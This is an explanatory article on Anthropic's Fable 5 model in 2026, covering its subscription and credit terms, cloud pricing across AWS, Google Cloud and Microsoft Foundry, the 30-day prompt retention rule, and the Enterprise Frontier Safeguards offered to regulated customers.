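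Individuals and small teams often use Claude through a monthly subscription with a usage limit instead of paying by the token. Anthropic included Fable 5 in these plans at launch, but only for two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use it, which are prepaid and charged at token prices.

| Date (2026) | Terms for subscribers |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Included in Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans until 22 June |
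| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model |
| 1 July | Included for up to half of the weekly limit until 7 July |
| 7 July | Anthropic moves the end date to 12 July |
| 12 July | Anthropic moves the end date to 19 July |
| 20 July | Max plans and premium seats keep it, for up to half of the weekly limit; Pro plans and standard seats need credits |

The export control order ended the first window after less than four of its 14 days. Artificial Analysis noted at launch that Fable 5 also used up subscribers' limits twice as fast as Opus.

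Anthropic announced the July extensions at the last minute. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reports that the first came hours before the deadline and the second in the early hours of 13 July, after the deadline. But Willison (2026) quoted the second announcement in a post dated 12 July, so it probably came before the deadline, which was midnight California time.

The terms of 20 July were still in force in early December, and they also cover Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* lists the newer Ultra plan among those that include the models. Free accounts cannot use them. Anthropic gave subscribers extra Fable usage for a limited time after it launched Fable 5.2.

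The included half is part of the normal weekly limit. Suppose a Max subscriber's limit covers 40 hours of Opus, and Fable uses the limit twice as fast, as it did in June. The subscriber could use half of the limit for ten hours of Fable and have 20 hours of Opus left.

Pro subscribers and teams with standard seats got a one-time credit of $100 per subscription or seat, up to $2,500 per team. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* set deadlines of 2 August to claim the credit and 17 September to spend it. At Fable 5's token prices, $100 would pay for almost three sessions like the one in the example.

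### Complaints, capacity and competition

Subscribers were annoyed by the repeated changes and the extra charge. On 7 July, Mehta (2026) pointed out in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* that this time Anthropic, not the government, was about to take the model away. Sood (2026) wrote in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* that anyone following the changes had probably struggled to keep up. Notebookcheck complained in September that people on Pro, the most popular paid plan, still had to pay for Fable on top of their $20 a month.

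Anthropic cited a shortage of computing power. It said at launch that demand would be very high and hard to predict, and that it would rather give subscribers early access for a short time than make them wait. This is plausible because subscribers pay the same fee however much of their limit they use, so a popular and expensive model can quickly overload the service. Charging by the token discourages heavy use and brings in money to pay for it.

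Capacity doesn't fully explain why Anthropic changed its mind in July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable. He asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. The timing fits his explanation, though by then Anthropic also had several weeks of data on demand. Willison also wondered whether the company would have to cut back on training new models in order to serve subscribers.

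Anthropic said in June that it aimed to restore Fable 5 as a standard part of subscription plans as quickly as it could. It did so for its more expensive plans within six weeks of launch, but in December it still had not done so for Pro subscribers.

### Access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Many companies buy Claude through a cloud provider they already use, which saves them a separate contract and bill. Fable 5 was available through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry until the suspension. Anthropic restored it to its own apps and API on 1 July, but cloud customers had to wait longer. Anthropic had promised only to restore the cloud versions "as quickly as possible". All three cloud versions were on Anthropic's price list by 31 August.

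| Where customers bought Fable 5 | Standard price | Processing kept in a chosen region | Half-price batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | $10 / $50 | $11 / $55, US only | Yes |
| AWS Bedrock | $10 / $50 | $11 / $55 | No |
| Google Vertex AI | $10 / $50 | $11 / $55 | Yes |
| Microsoft Foundry | $10 / $50 | Not listed | No |

A batch is a set of requests that can wait for an answer, such as requests to classify a large archive of documents overnight. The standard price was the same from every provider, so customers could choose one mainly for its other terms. Customers who bought through a cloud provider were still subject to Anthropic's new rule on storing data.

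### The 30-day retention rule

With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. It said it would use the data only for safety, not for training, would log every time an employee looked at it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

Anthropic wanted the data partly to find attacks spread across many requests. Someone could ask about a company's login system in one session, a flaw in its server software in another, and how to copy files unnoticed in a third, using a different account each time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also mentions attackers who steal a business customer's login details. Their traffic appears to come from a trusted company, so Anthropic needs to compare it with that company's normal use.

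The rule caused trouble for businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic processes prompts and answers without storing them, except as needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted in June that the rule overrode these agreements.

Regulated businesses had practical reasons to object. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its customers, change contracts and audit how the data is kept. Some rules also limit who may read material such as a law firm's confidential advice or reports about a drug's side effects. A promise to log each employee's access doesn't satisfy a rule that bars outsiders from seeing the material.

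### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1, as a replacement for these customers to use. It developed EFS with more than 100 businesses and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

| | June rule | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data is stored | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses |
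| Who controls the encryption keys | The provider, in the usual case | The customer, if the customer chooses |
| Who looks for misuse | Anthropic's automated systems, and sometimes its staff | Anthropic's automated systems |
| Who reviews an alert | Anthropic | The customer |

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider to store it and move it in and out. They also need their own staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns regulated firms.

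Anthropic says EFS gives customers the same privacy as zero data retention, but this is true only in that Anthropic doesn't hold the data. Customers still have to store it where Anthropic's systems can monitor it, according to The Stack. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether the promise also covers metadata and safety signals, and which countries' authorities could get access to the servers. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention by Anthropic remained the default even for Fable 5.2.

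EFS should work well when an outsider has stolen a company's login details, since the company has a strong reason to act on the alert. It seems less suited to cases where the customer is the attacker, because the alert then goes to the attacker. Anthropic can limit this risk by choosing carefully who is eligible.

EFS was not ready when Anthropic announced it. The company planned to introduce it in stages starting in the fall, and meanwhile let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. In November, Fable 5.2's product page still described EFS as pending and offered the same temporary arrangement. Anthropic had considered stored data necessary in June, but gave it up for these customers before the replacement was ready. Large, known businesses are unlikely to attack anyone themselves, but Anthropic had cited the theft of their accounts as one of the dangers.
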